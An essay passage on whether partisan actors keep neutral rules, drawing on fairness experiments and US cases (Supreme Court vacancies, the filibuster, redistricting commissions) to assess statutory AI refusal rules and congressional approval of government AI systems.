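The harvest took about eleven minutes, and the new field was imaginary. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) made people live with their choice for longer, and with real earnings. Before knowing how well they themselves would do, groups of five university students in North America discussed how a society should distribute income. Colleagues repeated the basic experiment in Poland.

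The groups could follow Rawls and make the poorest as well off as possible, or follow Harsanyi and maximise average income. They could also maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom, or while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. The students chose the guaranteed minimum in 78% of groups, mostly because they wanted to protect the poor without removing the incentive to work.

In 28 of the groups, the students then corrected spelling mistakes for pay. The experimenters taxed the better earners to bring the others up to the minimum, and repeated the cycle three times. The philosopher Robert Nozick had argued that people are entitled to what they earn, which suggests that high earners would turn against a rule they had thought fair in the abstract. A party that has just won an election may similarly feel entitled to the powers of office.

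Frohlich and Oppenheimer followed 105 students who worked under a guaranteed minimum income. Before the work began, 68 ranked it as the best principle, and 66 did afterwards. The high earners, whose taxes funded the minimum, did not turn against it. Their average satisfaction hardly changed, from 3.98 to 4.00. They were more satisfied than the recipients at both the start and the end, although the recipients were slightly more satisfied after the second round.

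This result may not support the veil more strongly than the harvest game does, because half of these students had not chosen the rule. The experimenters imposed a minimum on ten of the groups, and support for it held up there too. *Choosing Justice in Experimental Democracies with Production*, an earlier article (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1990), describes acceptance as particularly robust among those who had taken part in the choice. The rankings in the book suggest instead that the minimum was popular with nearly everyone and remained so, and choosing it may have had little to do with that.

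Students who had to agree unanimously became more confident in their rankings as they worked and paid tax, while the confidence of those who had decided by majority vote did not change. The contrast is only suggestive because the groups were small, at 46 and about 25 people. Still, it favours a refusal rule that both parties have agreed to over one narrowly passed on a party-line vote.

Helping to choose the rule also affected how much work some students did. Among students who received transfers, those in groups that had chosen their rule went from 3.7 corrections in the first round to 5.4 in the last, while those under an imposed rule went from 3.2 to 3.1. The groups had performed almost equally at the start, so the discussion alone had not motivated anyone to work harder. However, having a say had the most effect on the students the rule protected, and those who paid for the transfers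 worked about equally hard either way. The party in office is in the position of those who paid, and a refusal rule depends most on that party's loyalty.

### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

The order in which people learn things can alone bias their judgement. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, pairs of people tried to settle a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 after a collision with a car. Both people in each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. Some pairs learned which of them was the plaintiff and which the defendant before reading it, and others only afterwards.

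Pairs failed to settle more often when they knew their roles first. They had the same facts as the other pairs, and each side knew that its opponent had them too. The researchers think that people who already have a side notice and remember whatever supports it, and so sincerely disagree about what would be fair.

The pairs who learned their roles late formed a view of the case before discovering which side they were on, and still reached agreement more easily. Their even-handed first reading must have lasted at least through the negotiation. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers and found a difference in the same direction, but a "substantially smaller" one.

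Americans mostly met the question of AI refusal in the less favourable order, with a politician's position before the case itself, since many probably first heard of Anthropic's limits when Trump attacked those limits. If Congress debated the question well before an election, at least some people could read the case first.

More information won't necessarily help people who already have a side. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, had people negotiate under the threat of a strike that would cost both parties money. Each side's idea of a fair deal was biased towards its own interest, and the further apart those ideas were, the longer the strikes lasted. Background information about the dispute made the bias worse, presumably because it gave each side more facts to choose from, while bargaining reduced it. So the few members of Congress who negotiate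 a refusal rule may come to judge it with less bias than the colleagues and voters who only read about it.

### Keeping the rule and changing what it covers

In the experiments described so far, people either kept a rule or openly dropped it. In politics, supporters have a third, more comfortable option: they can keep believing in the rule but decide that it doesn't apply this time.

Krishnarajan tested something close to this in the autumn of 2020 with about 3,300 Americans. Each read about an unnamed senator who did something ordinary, such as holding a press conference to argue for or against Obamacare, the health insurance law. In some versions, the senator also broke a democratic norm, for instance by refusing to admit journalists from newspapers on the other side. Respondents said whether the senator's behaviour made the country more or less democratic.

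Many respondents couldn't separate how democratic an action was from whether they liked the policy it served. When a senator did something ordinary for a left-wing cause, 48% of right-wing respondents said it made the country "much less democratic". When the cause was right-wing, 46% of left-wing respondents said the same. Respondents were also more lenient towards violations that served a cause they favoured. Right-wing respondents rated a right-wing senator's violation as at least as democratic as a left-wing senator's ordinary politics.

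Krishnarajan describes two ways people arrive at such a view. In what he calls democratic transmission, they overlook the breach and substitute their approval of the policy for a judgement about democracy. In democratic elevation, they ask the broader question of whether the senator did something good for the country, rather than whether he followed the rules, and then treat what is good for the country as good for democracy too.

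People could easily do both with a refusal rule. Suppose the rule says that government AI must not monitor people because of their political views, and in 2029 the president orders a system to build files on the organisers of a protest movement. One supporter focuses on how dangerous the movement is and regards the files as ordinary policing. Another reasons that the rule exists to protect the country, that the movement threatens the country, and that nobody could have meant the rule to cover a case like this. Neither feels like a hypocrite, because both still support the rule, and a poll asking whether to keep it would show no change.

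If developers had trained the rule into the model, the model might refuse the order anyway. The president's supporters would then say that the software had misunderstood its instructions and ask for a corrected version. After several such corrections, the rule's wording could stay the same while the rule blocked fewer and fewer orders.

The two parties may also have different ideas of what a rule protects. Petrova mentions a theory that Democrats prioritize access to voting and Republicans prioritize the security of elections. Both could sincerely sign a rule that forbids using AI to interfere with an election. If officials then ordered a system to find suspicious names on the voter rolls, many Democrats would consider that interference, while many Republicans would think it prevented interference.

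One detail of Krishnarajan's design suggests that committing to a standard in advance offers little protection against bias. Before reading about any senator, each respondent picked the feature of democracy that mattered most to them, such as people's freedom to assemble and speak. Respondents later answered a question about how the senator's behaviour affected that feature. Whichever feature they had picked, they judged the effect differently for political allies and opponents.

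Some of these answers may have expressed partisan feeling rather than belief. A respondent who calls a rival's press conference undemocratic might only mean that she can't stand him. Krishnarajan tried to allow for this by first asking whether people approved of the senator, so that they could express their feelings about him before the question about democracy. That may not have been enough, but it matters little to whether a refusal rule survives. A voter who says that the president's files aren't surveillance helps him just as much if she doesn't believe it. In a later essay, *'Rationalising democracy'*, Krishnarajan suggests that such reasoning may help explain why elected leaders so often escape punishment at the polls.

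He found the same pattern when he ran the main part of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies, though it was weaker in old, well-functioning ones. Its strength therefore seems to depend on political conditions, and an American refusal rule would start under rather poor ones.

The practical lesson is to settle as many cases as possible beforehand. Negotiators could write out twenty specific orders, have members of both parties say publicly which ones the rule forbids, and attach the answers to the statute. Someone who had listed the protest files as forbidden in 2026 would find it hard to call them policing in 2029. People would still interpret new kinds of orders as they pleased.

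### From a £1.50 bonus to the presidency

Participants in the harvest game could not reinterpret their principle in this way. A bar chart showed whom the assistant had helped, so anyone who wanted to abandon their principle had to openly choose the other of the two. The 66% loyalty rate therefore measures only whether participants openly kept their principle. A smaller share of a governing party's supporters would probably both keep a refusal rule and apply it honestly.

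Weidinger and Gabriel call the study a proof of concept with a fairly small number of online participants, and say that democratic processes are still necessary for deciding what AI should do (*Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?*, Nautilus, 2023). The team also told PsyPost that the results might differ for other uses of AI or in other countries (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023).

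Going from a game about sharing out trees to restraining a government would be a large step. In the game, the only choice was whom the assistant would help, whereas a refusal rule stops it from helping whoever is in charge. Being fair in the game also cost little, because unfairness paid only about a pound, while control of a national government is worth far more than any laboratory can offer.

Party loyalty is probably a bigger obstacle to keeping a rule than money is. A player in the harvest game who abandons the worst-off for a bonus benefits only herself, and most people find that slightly shameful. A senator who votes to free his president from a refusal rule can tell himself that he is being loyal to his colleagues, his voters and the policies he has worked for all his life. Weidinger and colleagues found that left-right views hardly influenced which principle people chose, and they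 hope the veil might help people of different politics to agree. But the game did not test party loyalty, because nobody knew how the other players voted and the fields did not belong to parties.

Also, no one tried to talk the participants out of their first choice. When Republican support for a nonpartisan civil service fell in 2025, Trump and his allies had been arguing against it for years. A president who wanted to escape a refusal rule would give his voters a ready-made reinterpretation, and they would hear it many times from people they trust before anyone asked their opinion.

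These experiments may overstate how readily legislators would abandon a rule, because the participants decided anonymously. The software told participants in the harvest game that the other players would never learn who had made the decision, so they could change their minds without embarrassment. Members of Congress vote in public, and opponents would replay their old speeches. Members could easily explain away a speech in favour of "responsible limits on AI", but they would find it much harder to explain away one that had named the order the president has just given.

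## What happened when neutral political rules came to bind their supporters

In 2016 Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, opposed a vote on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court, arguing that voters should first choose the next president. He promised to apply the same principle to a Republican president. "I want you to use my words against me," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Graham says he has "different view" of SCOTUS confirmations after Kavanaugh* (2020). After Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September 2020, Graham, by then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, pushed President Trump's nominee through the committee. The Senate confirmed the nominee eight days before the election.

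Several rules that American politicians or voters presented as neutral later restrained the people who had backed them. These cases weren't randomly assigned, so they can't isolate causes as an experiment can. But the stakes were real, and years often passed between when people promised to follow a rule and when it worked against them.

### Supreme Court vacancies in election years

In June 1992, Joe Biden, then chair of the Judiciary Committee, suggested a rule against filling a Supreme Court seat in an election year, but the Senate never adopted one. No seat was empty at the time. He urged President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, not to nominate anyone before the November election if a justice retired that summer. Biden could not know who would win the election, but he knew the rule would delay a Republican president's nominee. As vice president in 2016 he supported Merrick Garland's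 nomination, and in 2020 he called Trump's election-year appointment "rushed and unprecedented".

Graham's promise came closer to the partisan veil, because it covered a future vacancy under a president not yet known. It also required no sacrifice from him in 2016, when Republicans were using the same principle to hold a seat open for a Republican to fill. Greenberg (2020), in *Sen. Lindsey Graham flip-flops on filling a Supreme Court vacancy*, notes that Graham took the same position in 2018. Trump was then in office, so the promise could restrain only Republicans at the next election, although there was still no vacancy.

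According to KRCB, Graham said in 2020 that Garland's case had been different because one party held the presidency and the other the Senate. He could easily have included that condition in his 2016 promise but didn't. In a letter to Democrats that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2020) published, he also said that their treatment of Brett Kavanaugh, whom Trump had nominated in 2018, had changed his mind. But he had renewed the promise in October 2018, days after the angriest of Kavanaugh's hearings.

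Graham made a better argument in his letter, that "if the shoe were on the other foot, you would do the same". Most of the politicians in Bram's surveys believed this of their opponents, and Graham had no way of checking it. Democrats had switched sides too. They had demanded a vote on Garland, but Senate Judiciary Committee Democrats (2020) asked Graham to wait until after the inauguration before considering a nominee for Ginsburg's seat. They could reply that they were only holding Republicans to a rule Republicans had made, and that Ginsburg's seat fell vacant less than seven weeks before an election, while the seat Garland was nominated to fill fell vacant almost nine months before one.

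South Carolina re-elected Graham by ten points that November, although voters had heard his old promise many times. At least in a safe state, a politician could break a clear public promise about a specific case and keep his seat.

Democrats may now extend the precedent. They take control of the Senate in January 2027, with two years of Trump's term left. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, told the Associated Press that they would not allow "a right-winger on the court", but Boston 25 News' *Republicans rammed through Supreme Court nominees* reports that he declined to say whether he would hold a seat open until after the 2028 election. Senator Ruben Gallego was blunter, saying "we've got to do exactly what McConnell did to us", in The New Republic's *The Democrats Are Finally Growing a Spine*. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader, had blocked Garland for about ten months. Democrats could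 hold a seat open for more than twice as long if they started in early 2027.

### The filibuster

The Senate's 60-vote threshold for ending debate, loosely called the filibuster, lets 41 senators block most bills. It helps whichever party is in the minority, and nearly every senator can expect to be on both sides of it over a long career. But it is only a Senate rule, and a party-line vote could abolish it (Michigan Public, 2026).

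Pramila Jayapal, a House Democrat from Seattle who led her party's progressive caucus, had long called for abolishing the filibuster. After Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in November 2024, a reporter asked whether she still wanted it gone. According to The Columbian, she said no, but added that she would have if Democrats had won all three, "because we have to show that government can deliver". She denied that the two positions were "in opposition", according to a longer quotation in the Washington Examiner's *Jayapal admits she only wanted to nuke filibuster when Democrats controlled Senate*.

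She is partly right, because a person can think the Senate would work better without a filibuster and still decline to abolish it once it starts to protect them. However, opponents can see from her answer that her view of the rule depends on who gains, which gives them no reason to keep it. Adam Schiff, now a Democratic senator from California, made a more consistent case for abolition. In a quotation collected by the Senate Republican Leader's office (2025), he said he would accept "wild swings in policy" in exchange for a majority that can pass laws, which means accepting Republican laws too. Trump's reason was simpler, as Common Dreams quotes him as wanting abolition "in order to take advantage of the Democrats".

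Senate majorities have behaved better than these quotations suggest. One party held the presidency and both houses in 2017–18, 2021–22 and 2025–26, and each time the filibuster for ordinary bills survived. In January 2022 it survived because two Democrats, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, voted with the Republicans. Under Trump, the Republican leader John Thune said too few of his senators wanted to end it. He rejected the argument that Democrats would abolish it anyway, saying "we're not going to hand them the keys". Twitchy quoted and mocked him in *John Thune Pleads With Democrats Not to Nuke the Filibuster* (2026).

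Senator Mike Lee of Utah drew the opposite conclusion from the same fear. Lee had defended the filibuster for years but turned against it during the fight over the SAVE America Act, a Republican election bill, according to RedState's *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement* (2026). After Republicans lost the 2026 midterms, he argued that if Democrats meant to end the filibuster in January, Republicans should end it first and use their last month in control. The same reasoning raised the gain from repeal in the earlier model. As of early December, Thune was still resisting it.

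The filibuster restrains majorities less than it appears to. Between them, Democrats in 2013 and Republicans in 2017 removed the 60-vote requirement for judges and other nominees. The Senate can also pass many spending measures by simple majority under a separate budget procedure, which Republicans turned to in spring 2026 to pay for immigration enforcement. The filibuster has lasted partly because majorities can get some of the things they want most without 60 votes.

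Democrats are about to face the same choice. They will have 56 Senate seats, and *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026) describes a party split over what to do. But Trump could veto anything they passed, so *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) argues that even the most sweeping change might have no effect until 2029. If Democrats leave the filibuster alone in 2027, they will have given up very little, so their decision won't prove that they acted on principle. They will face a proper test in 2029 if they win the presidency and keep both houses.

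### Redistricting commissions in California and Virginia

States redraw their districts for the House of Representatives after the census every ten years. In most states the legislature draws the map, and the majority often draws it to keep its own party in office. Some states have given the job to a commission instead.

In 2010, California's voters gave an independent commission the power to draw congressional maps. Democrats controlled the legislature and had the most to lose, and some leading Democrats in Congress backed a rival measure that would have abolished the commission. Voters rejected that measure by about 59% to 41% on the same day that they elected a Democratic governor. Many Democrats must therefore have chosen a rule that could lose their own party seats, although the commission had not yet drawn a map and nobody knew how many seats were at stake.

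In 2025 Texas Republicans, at Trump's urging, redrew their state's congressional map mid-decade to win five more seats. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with Proposition 50, which replaced the map drawn by the state's redistricting commission with one meant to win five more seats for Democrats. The new map covers three elections, and the commission resumes its work in 2031 (PBS News, 2025). Voters approved the proposition in November 2025, with nearly 65% in favour in the early returns reported by CalMatters.

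Official counts don't record how each party's supporters voted, but registration figures set some limits. The Missoula Current reports that about 45% of California's registered voters were Democrats, 25% were Republicans and 30% were neither. If turnout matched registration, and every Democrat voted yes and every Republican voted no, about two-thirds of the remaining voters must have voted yes. Newsom had persuaded many people outside his party, though not everywhere. Tuolumne County's *Proposition 50* (2025) records 62% against in that rural county.

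Many Democratic legislators in Virginia turned against a redistricting amendment after their party won the majority. The state's constitution requires the legislature to pass an amendment twice, with an election in between, before voters decide. Legislators casting the first vote therefore don't know who will hold the majority at the second. In 2019, when Republicans narrowly held both chambers, an amendment creating a bipartisan redistricting commission passed with large majorities from both parties. Democrats then won both chambers. When the amendment came back in 2020, the House of Delegates passed it 54 to 46, with only nine Democrats in favor. Some Black legislators objected that it did too little to protect minority voters, but many of their Democratic colleagues had supported the same text a year earlier. Voters approved it by about two to one.

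Democrats tried to bypass the commission five years later. The Senate passed a new amendment on party lines on October 31, 2025 (WHRO, 2026), and both chambers passed it again in January. It would have let the legislature draw a temporary map and returned redistricting to the commission after the 2030 census. Democrats held six of Virginia's eleven House seats and expected the new map to give them an advantage in ten. In April 2026 voters approved the amendment by 1,604,276 to 1,499,393, in the unofficial count reported by The Highland County Press.

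On May 8 the Virginia Supreme Court struck down the redistricting amendment by four votes to three. JURIST's *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down voter-approved partisan redistricting amendment* explains that the legislature first passed the amendment after early voting had begun in the 2025 election, so the majority found that it had not met the requirement of an intervening election. The dissenters thought it was enough that the legislature voted before election day. A week later the U.S. Supreme Court refused to suspend the ruling (docket entry, *No. 25A1240*, 2026).

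The court enforced a timetable for passing amendments rather than a principle of fair maps, so Democrats can start again. They gained two seats in November 2026 under the old map, but Farnsworth writes in *The Perils of Re-Dedistricting in Virginia* that they are considering another referendum before the 2028 election. To meet the court's test, they would have to pass the amendment once before early voting starts in autumn 2027 and a second time in early 2028.

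### Rules that held

Colorado's voters created an independent redistricting commission in 2018, and Democrats later proposed a map designed to give them an outsized advantage in seven of the state's eight districts. The commission is still in charge of redistricting because the state supreme court blocked the measure before voters could decide, according to CBS News' *Colorado voters reject Amendment 86 to clarify congressional redistricting process*. In November 2026 voters also rejected a conservative group's proposal to forbid partisan redrawing between censuses, which opponents had argued would leave Colorado unable to answer Republican maps elsewhere. So the commission survived, but not because Democratic voters accepted a disadvantage to keep it.

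Missouri is more encouraging. Trump carried the state by 18 points in 2024, yet its voters threw out a Republican map that would have given his party another seat, as KJZZ's *Maryland voters set up redistricting fight for 2028* (2026) reports. Some voters may have been punishing Republicans in a bad year for the party. In Georgia, Republican governor Brian Kemp refused to call the legislature back to redraw the map after a Democrat won the race to succeed him. His party knew it would lose the governorship in two months, which is when the temptation to change the rules should be strongest.

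The limit on presidential terms has the best record. A Republican Congress proposed the Twenty-Second Amendment in 1947, after Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, had won four elections. It exempted Harry Truman, the Democrat then in office, so it did not target him. It first restrained Dwight Eisenhower, a popular Republican. He left on time, and so has every re-elected president since. Trump talked in 2025 about a third term, then conceded that October that he was not allowed to run.

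Term limits have been less effective elsewhere. Evo Morales's party led the writing of Bolivia's 2009 constitution, which limited presidents to two consecutive terms. In 2013 the constitutional court ruled that his first term didn't count because it had begun under the old constitution. In 2016 voters refused to lift the limit for him, but the court decided in 2017 that limits on re-election violated human rights, and he ran again in 2019.

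### Why some rules lasted longer

| Rule | What it takes to remove it | Whom it binds | What happened when it bound its supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Supreme Court appointments in an election year | Nothing, since it was only a promise | Whichever party holds the presidency | Republicans dropped it in 2020 |
| 60 votes to end Senate debate | A majority of senators | Each party in turn | Majorities kept it for most bills and removed it for nominees |
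| California's commission | A statewide vote | One state | Voters suspended it until 2031 |
| Virginia's commission | Two votes of the legislature with an election between them, then a statewide vote | One state | Voters set it aside and a court restored it |
| Two-term limit for US presidents | Two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states | Each party in turn | Every president has obeyed it |

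Entrenchment, which means making a rule hard to repeal, only partly explains these outcomes. The filibuster is among the easiest of these rules to remove, yet it has outlasted three unified governments. California's commission lost by almost two to one even though it had constitutional status. Entrenchment mattered most in Virginia, where the majority was narrow and had little time. It can stop a party that has little time and the support of just over half the voters, but probably not one with the support of 65%.

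Clear wording is necessary but not enough to protect a rule. A two-term limit is clear, yet Morales found judges who counted his terms differently. California's voters openly suspended their commission's powers rather than reinterpreting them, apparently without embarrassment.

The best single explanation for which rules lasted is whether the other side must obey them too. The two longest-lasting rules bind each party in turn, while a state commission binds whichever party is strong in that state but not its rivals in other states. Graham's promise shows that it isn't enough for a rule to apply to both sides on paper. Democrats had already lost a seat under it, but nothing compelled Republicans to follow it when their turn came.

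A handful of cases can't settle this. The two-term limit is entrenched, clear and mutual, so no one can tell which quality has preserved it. The choice of cases also overrepresents broken commitments. Reporters cover a senator who breaks his word far more than one who keeps it, and Graham became famous because he had practically dared people to remember his. A majority leader who considers changing a rule and decides against it often leaves no record. About one-fifth of the states adopted new House maps before the 2026 midterms, according to Associated Press' *Mississippi lawmakers approve new state Supreme Court voting districts* (2026). Many of the other states had nothing to gain from new maps, and nobody has counted those that held back on principle.

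### Answering a breach elsewhere

Opponents of Proposition 50 called it hypocritical. Power 107's *California voters approve congressional redistricting measure* quotes Kevin Kiley, a Republican congressman who stood to lose his seat, as saying "if you disagree with gerrymandering, then you should vote no".

Supporters replied that they still believed in neutral maps but would not follow the rule alone. This argument deserves to be taken seriously because the House is a national body. If Texas draws a map to gain five Republican seats and California keeps a neutral one, the House tilts by five seats even though California's own districts are fair. A voter can want commissions in all fifty states and still think that having one only in her own state makes the House less fair.

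There is some evidence that Democrats sincerely wanted independent redistricting nationwide. In 2021 the House passed a bill that would have required every state to use an independent commission to draw its congressional map. Nearly every Democrat and no Republican voted for it, and Senate Republicans blocked it with a filibuster. That vote is better evidence than anything Democrats said in 2025. It is still imperfect evidence, because Republicans controlled the drawing of more districts at the time and a national rule would probably have hurt them more than Democrats.

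If the argument is sincere, the exemption should also be no larger than the breach and should end when the breach does. California did fairly well on this. It named Texas in the ballot title, drew a map intended to gain the same number of seats, and set an end date. But the map stays in force until that date even if Texas restores its old districts.

Maryland did much worse. In November 2026 its voters approved an amendment on congressional redistricting. WMAR-2 News' *Maryland voters approve congressional redistricting amendment, AP projects* reports that Governor Wes Moore defended it as a response to Trump, who "does not get to rewrite the rules for his allies". Phillips points out in *Question 3 Leaves Maryland's Constitution With No Test for Congressional Maps* that the text doesn't depend on what other states do. It permanently removes the state's requirement that congressional districts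 be compact and respect natural boundaries. Democrats already hold seven of Maryland's eight seats. The amendment failed to win a majority in any of the ten counties that lie wholly inside the one Republican district.

Virginia's second attempt would be harder to defend than its first. Farnsworth reports that Texas Republicans lost a net seat under a map meant to gain them five, while California's Democrats won all five seats they wanted. If Virginia drew a new map in 2028, it would be responding to a plan that had mostly failed. But no one keeps a tally that both parties accept, so each can always claim to be the injured side.

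Graham, complaining about Kavanaugh's treatment, and Newsom, complaining about Texas, both said that the other party had already stopped following the rule. Texas had passed a public law with a map attached, so anyone could check what it did. But whether Democrats had treated Kavanaugh badly enough for earlier promises to lapse was a matter of opinion, and Graham was judging it in his own favour.

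Retaliation also harms people who had no part in the breach, such as a Republican in northern California who lost her representative when the state redrew its districts in response to Texas's map.

### A refusal rule that binds one vendor

Anthropic was in roughly California's position in February 2026, because its competitors did not have to keep the two limits it kept. If the government can quickly buy an equally good model that carries out the disputed order, the vendor that refuses loses a contract without making the people it meant to protect any safer.

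A competitor could then use the argument for Proposition 50 and say that it won't observe a limit alone. The argument is much weaker there, because surveillance programmes don't offset each other the way the two maps partly do in the House, where five extra Democratic seats in California offset five extra Republican seats in Texas. A second vendor that drops its limit only gives the government another way to do what the first refused to do. If a Republican administration used AI to build files on Democratic organisers and a Democratic one later did the same to Republicans, the second programme would put more people in the files without undoing the earlier harm.

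A statute that covered every vendor would remove the excuse, much as a national requirement for commissions would have removed California's. But it would bind the parties one after the other, as the two-term limit does, so whichever party governed first would have to obey it before seeing whether its rival would. Congress could reduce that problem by also covering sales to state governments, since both parties always govern some states. The rule would then bind both a Republican governor of Texas and a Democratic governor of California from its first day, and each party could see whether the other was complying.

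## Bipartisan oversight of government AI

Congress would still have to decide what such a statute forbids, and would be writing rules for AI systems that nobody has built yet. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress should also approve the government's riskiest systems one at a time, an idea he borrows from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials.

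He argues that the soldiers and civil servants a president depends on have reasons to resist abuses, because they have values of their own and can go to prison for breaking the law. Prison and disgrace would not deter a government AI system, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. Choosing that system would then matter at least as much as choosing the head of the department, whose appointment the Senate already has a say in.

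### How Congress would approve a system

Congress would first name what O'Keefe calls "Protected Use Cases", areas where AI could seriously damage the constitutional order and where a remedy after the fact would do little good. He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, but doesn't claim the list is complete. Many agencies would fall outside these areas.

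A statute would then ban AI in those areas unless Congress had expressly allowed it. The Posse Comitatus Act similarly bars regular troops from domestic law enforcement without express authorisation. Congress would exempt narrow AI systems, which are unlikely to replace many civil servants. It would also exempt testing and development, because an agency can't propose a system it isn't allowed to build. A generous budget for prototypes would attract vendors who might otherwise fear that Congress would reject their work.

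Once a prototype was ready, the executive would send Congress a report on its models, safeguards, test results, and permitted users and uses. Congress could bargain over any of these. It might demand regular reports, set an expiry date, or make the approval lapse if the executive ignored a safeguard. To approve the system, Congress would pass an ordinary bill for the president to sign. The ban would still cover every other system, and officials and vendors who wilfully broke it would face civil and criminal penalties.

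Few members of Congress could judge such a report without help, so O'Keefe proposes a new office, provisionally called the Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO. Majority and minority staff would each assess proposed systems for their own side, while shared nonpartisan staff would handle less contentious work. The majority would get more money, with protections for the minority. O'Keefe does not want Congress to depend on executive agencies for information about the executive branch's AI systems.

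A refusal rule could be one of the conditions of approval. For example, Congress could approve an investigative system only if its developer had trained it to decline requests to look for offences by a named candidate.

### Why rules written in advance leave gaps

O'Keefe earlier argued that government AI should be designed to follow the law, and he still wants firm rules. But he worries that the law has gaps and that a clever system will be good at finding them. Exploiting a gap is legal by definition, so a system that follows the law perfectly can still do it.

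He gives the example of a system that searches purchased data, security camera footage, intelligence and ordinary paperwork such as mortgage applications for possible crimes, then obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of unnoticed offences, and a malicious government could use it against its opponents while sparing its friends. Every defendant might be guilty, and courts seldom accept selective prosecution as a defence, so the victims would have little recourse. Neither a rule that AI must obey the law nor an "any lawful use" contract would prevent this.

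The other difficulty is that safe behaviour depends on many design choices, which Congress cannot list in advance. Developers' AI constitutions combine firm prohibitions with descriptions of good character. A statute that required "good character" of government AI would be too vague to be useful, but senators could examine how a particular system had behaved in tests, much as they examine a nominee's past conduct.

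This is persuasive about the gaps, but it gives up the partisan veil. Members of Congress judging a finished system know which president will use it first, so the habits that Bram found in politicians return. The default ban partly makes up for this, because Congress could pass it before an election and leave the exceptions until afterwards. A new president who wanted to build files on protesters would then need their party to introduce a bill and vote for it, rather than just having government lawyers decide that the files weren't surveillance.

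### If Congress cannot agree

O'Keefe himself raises the objection of gridlock. Congress is polarised and unpopular, and sending it more technical decisions could leave the government unable to use tools it needs. He answers that automating the executive without more oversight would be disastrous, and that detailed control has precedents, since early Congresses decided how many troops the country had and what rations they got.

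That answer shows that somebody should oversee these systems, but not that Congress can. A better defence is that gridlock would leave the ban in place. If the parties can't agree on a system for choosing whom to prosecute, human prosecutors keep choosing. Some criminals the system would have caught would escape, but for the uses on his list, that real harm is probably smaller than the harm from a mistake. The argument would be much weaker for pensions or weather forecasts, so it matters that he keeps the list short.

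The proposal is harder to defend on speed, because developers replace their models often and an approval for one named system could be out of date by the time the president signed it. O'Keefe would let Congress allow certain changes in advance, such as security fixes, and forbid others, such as adapting the software to riskier uses. Replacing the underlying model, which is the change agencies would most often want, falls somewhere between the two.

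Congress recently let a surveillance power lapse, which gives some idea of what gridlock would look like. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. In doing so, they also pick up Americans' messages, which they can search later. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the House voted to renew the law in April 2026, the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill on June 5, and the law expired that month.

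Collection continued anyway, because existing court orders allow it until March 17, 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the number of communications collected had not dropped substantially. So the expiry date neither crippled the agencies nor restrained them much. O'Keefe's ban would have no force if it allowed similar transitional arrangements.

Members were also thinking about the next Congress. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged the administration to renew the law before January, when it would get "a very different 702". Others wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Reform groups objected that this would deny members a separate vote on requiring warrants. A president's allies could attach approval of an AI system to a defence bill in the same way, and members who disliked the system would have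 to accept it or vote against soldiers' pay.

### If the majority backs its own president

A majority that approves everything would be more dangerous than one that approves nothing. O'Keefe addresses this only indirectly. He concedes that Congress has not checked presidents as the framers expected, and he gives the minority its own experts, but they have no votes. His model, the confirmation process, is also discouraging, because senators now confirm nominees by simple majority, and a president whose party holds the Senate can get most of them through.

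He does not mention that an approval under his scheme would be an ordinary bill, so unlike a confirmation, it would normally need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. If a Democrat won the presidency in 2028 and the party still had its 56 seats, at least four Republicans would have to agree before a system could be used. The minority's experts would then be advising senators whose votes the president needed. If either party abolished the filibuster, the majority could approve systems or repeal the ban by itself.

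How long an approval lasts also matters. Congress could withdraw an approval only by passing another law, which the president could veto. A party that approved a system for its own president without an expiry date would therefore also be approving it for the next president, and might think harder about the safeguards. O'Keefe recommends expiry dates for especially risky systems. But if an approval expired on the day of the next inauguration, the majority could give its own president a powerful tool knowing that no rival would inherit it. An expiry date about a year into the next presidential term would restore some of the partisan veil and give the new Congress a chance to reconsider.

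The scheme must first become law, so either a president must sign a bill that limits presidential power or Congress must override a veto. This is most plausible if the ban starts with the next presidency, as with the delayed statute described earlier.

### The disputed limits in the defence bill

In 2026, members of Congress took a more familiar approach and tried to write Anthropic's two limits into law. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced her bill on March 17, less than three weeks after Trump banned the company. The press release *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) lists the bill's three prohibitions. Several more bills followed by June, including one from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which *RAIDA One Pager* (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) summarises. All the sponsors in the table are Democrats.

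| Sponsors | Main limits on the Defense Department | What became of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | No killing by autonomous weapons without human authorisation, no AI spying on Americans, no AI launch of nuclear weapons | Referred to committee, with no later action recorded |
| Gillibrand | Similar limits, and no AI targeting of nuclear weapons | Committee text omits the ban on nuclear targeting |
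| Coons and Reed | Human judgement over AI systems, no mass surveillance of people inside the US | Committee text largely follows it |
| Kelly and Subramanyam | Human responsibility for the use of force | Committee text includes substantial parts of it |

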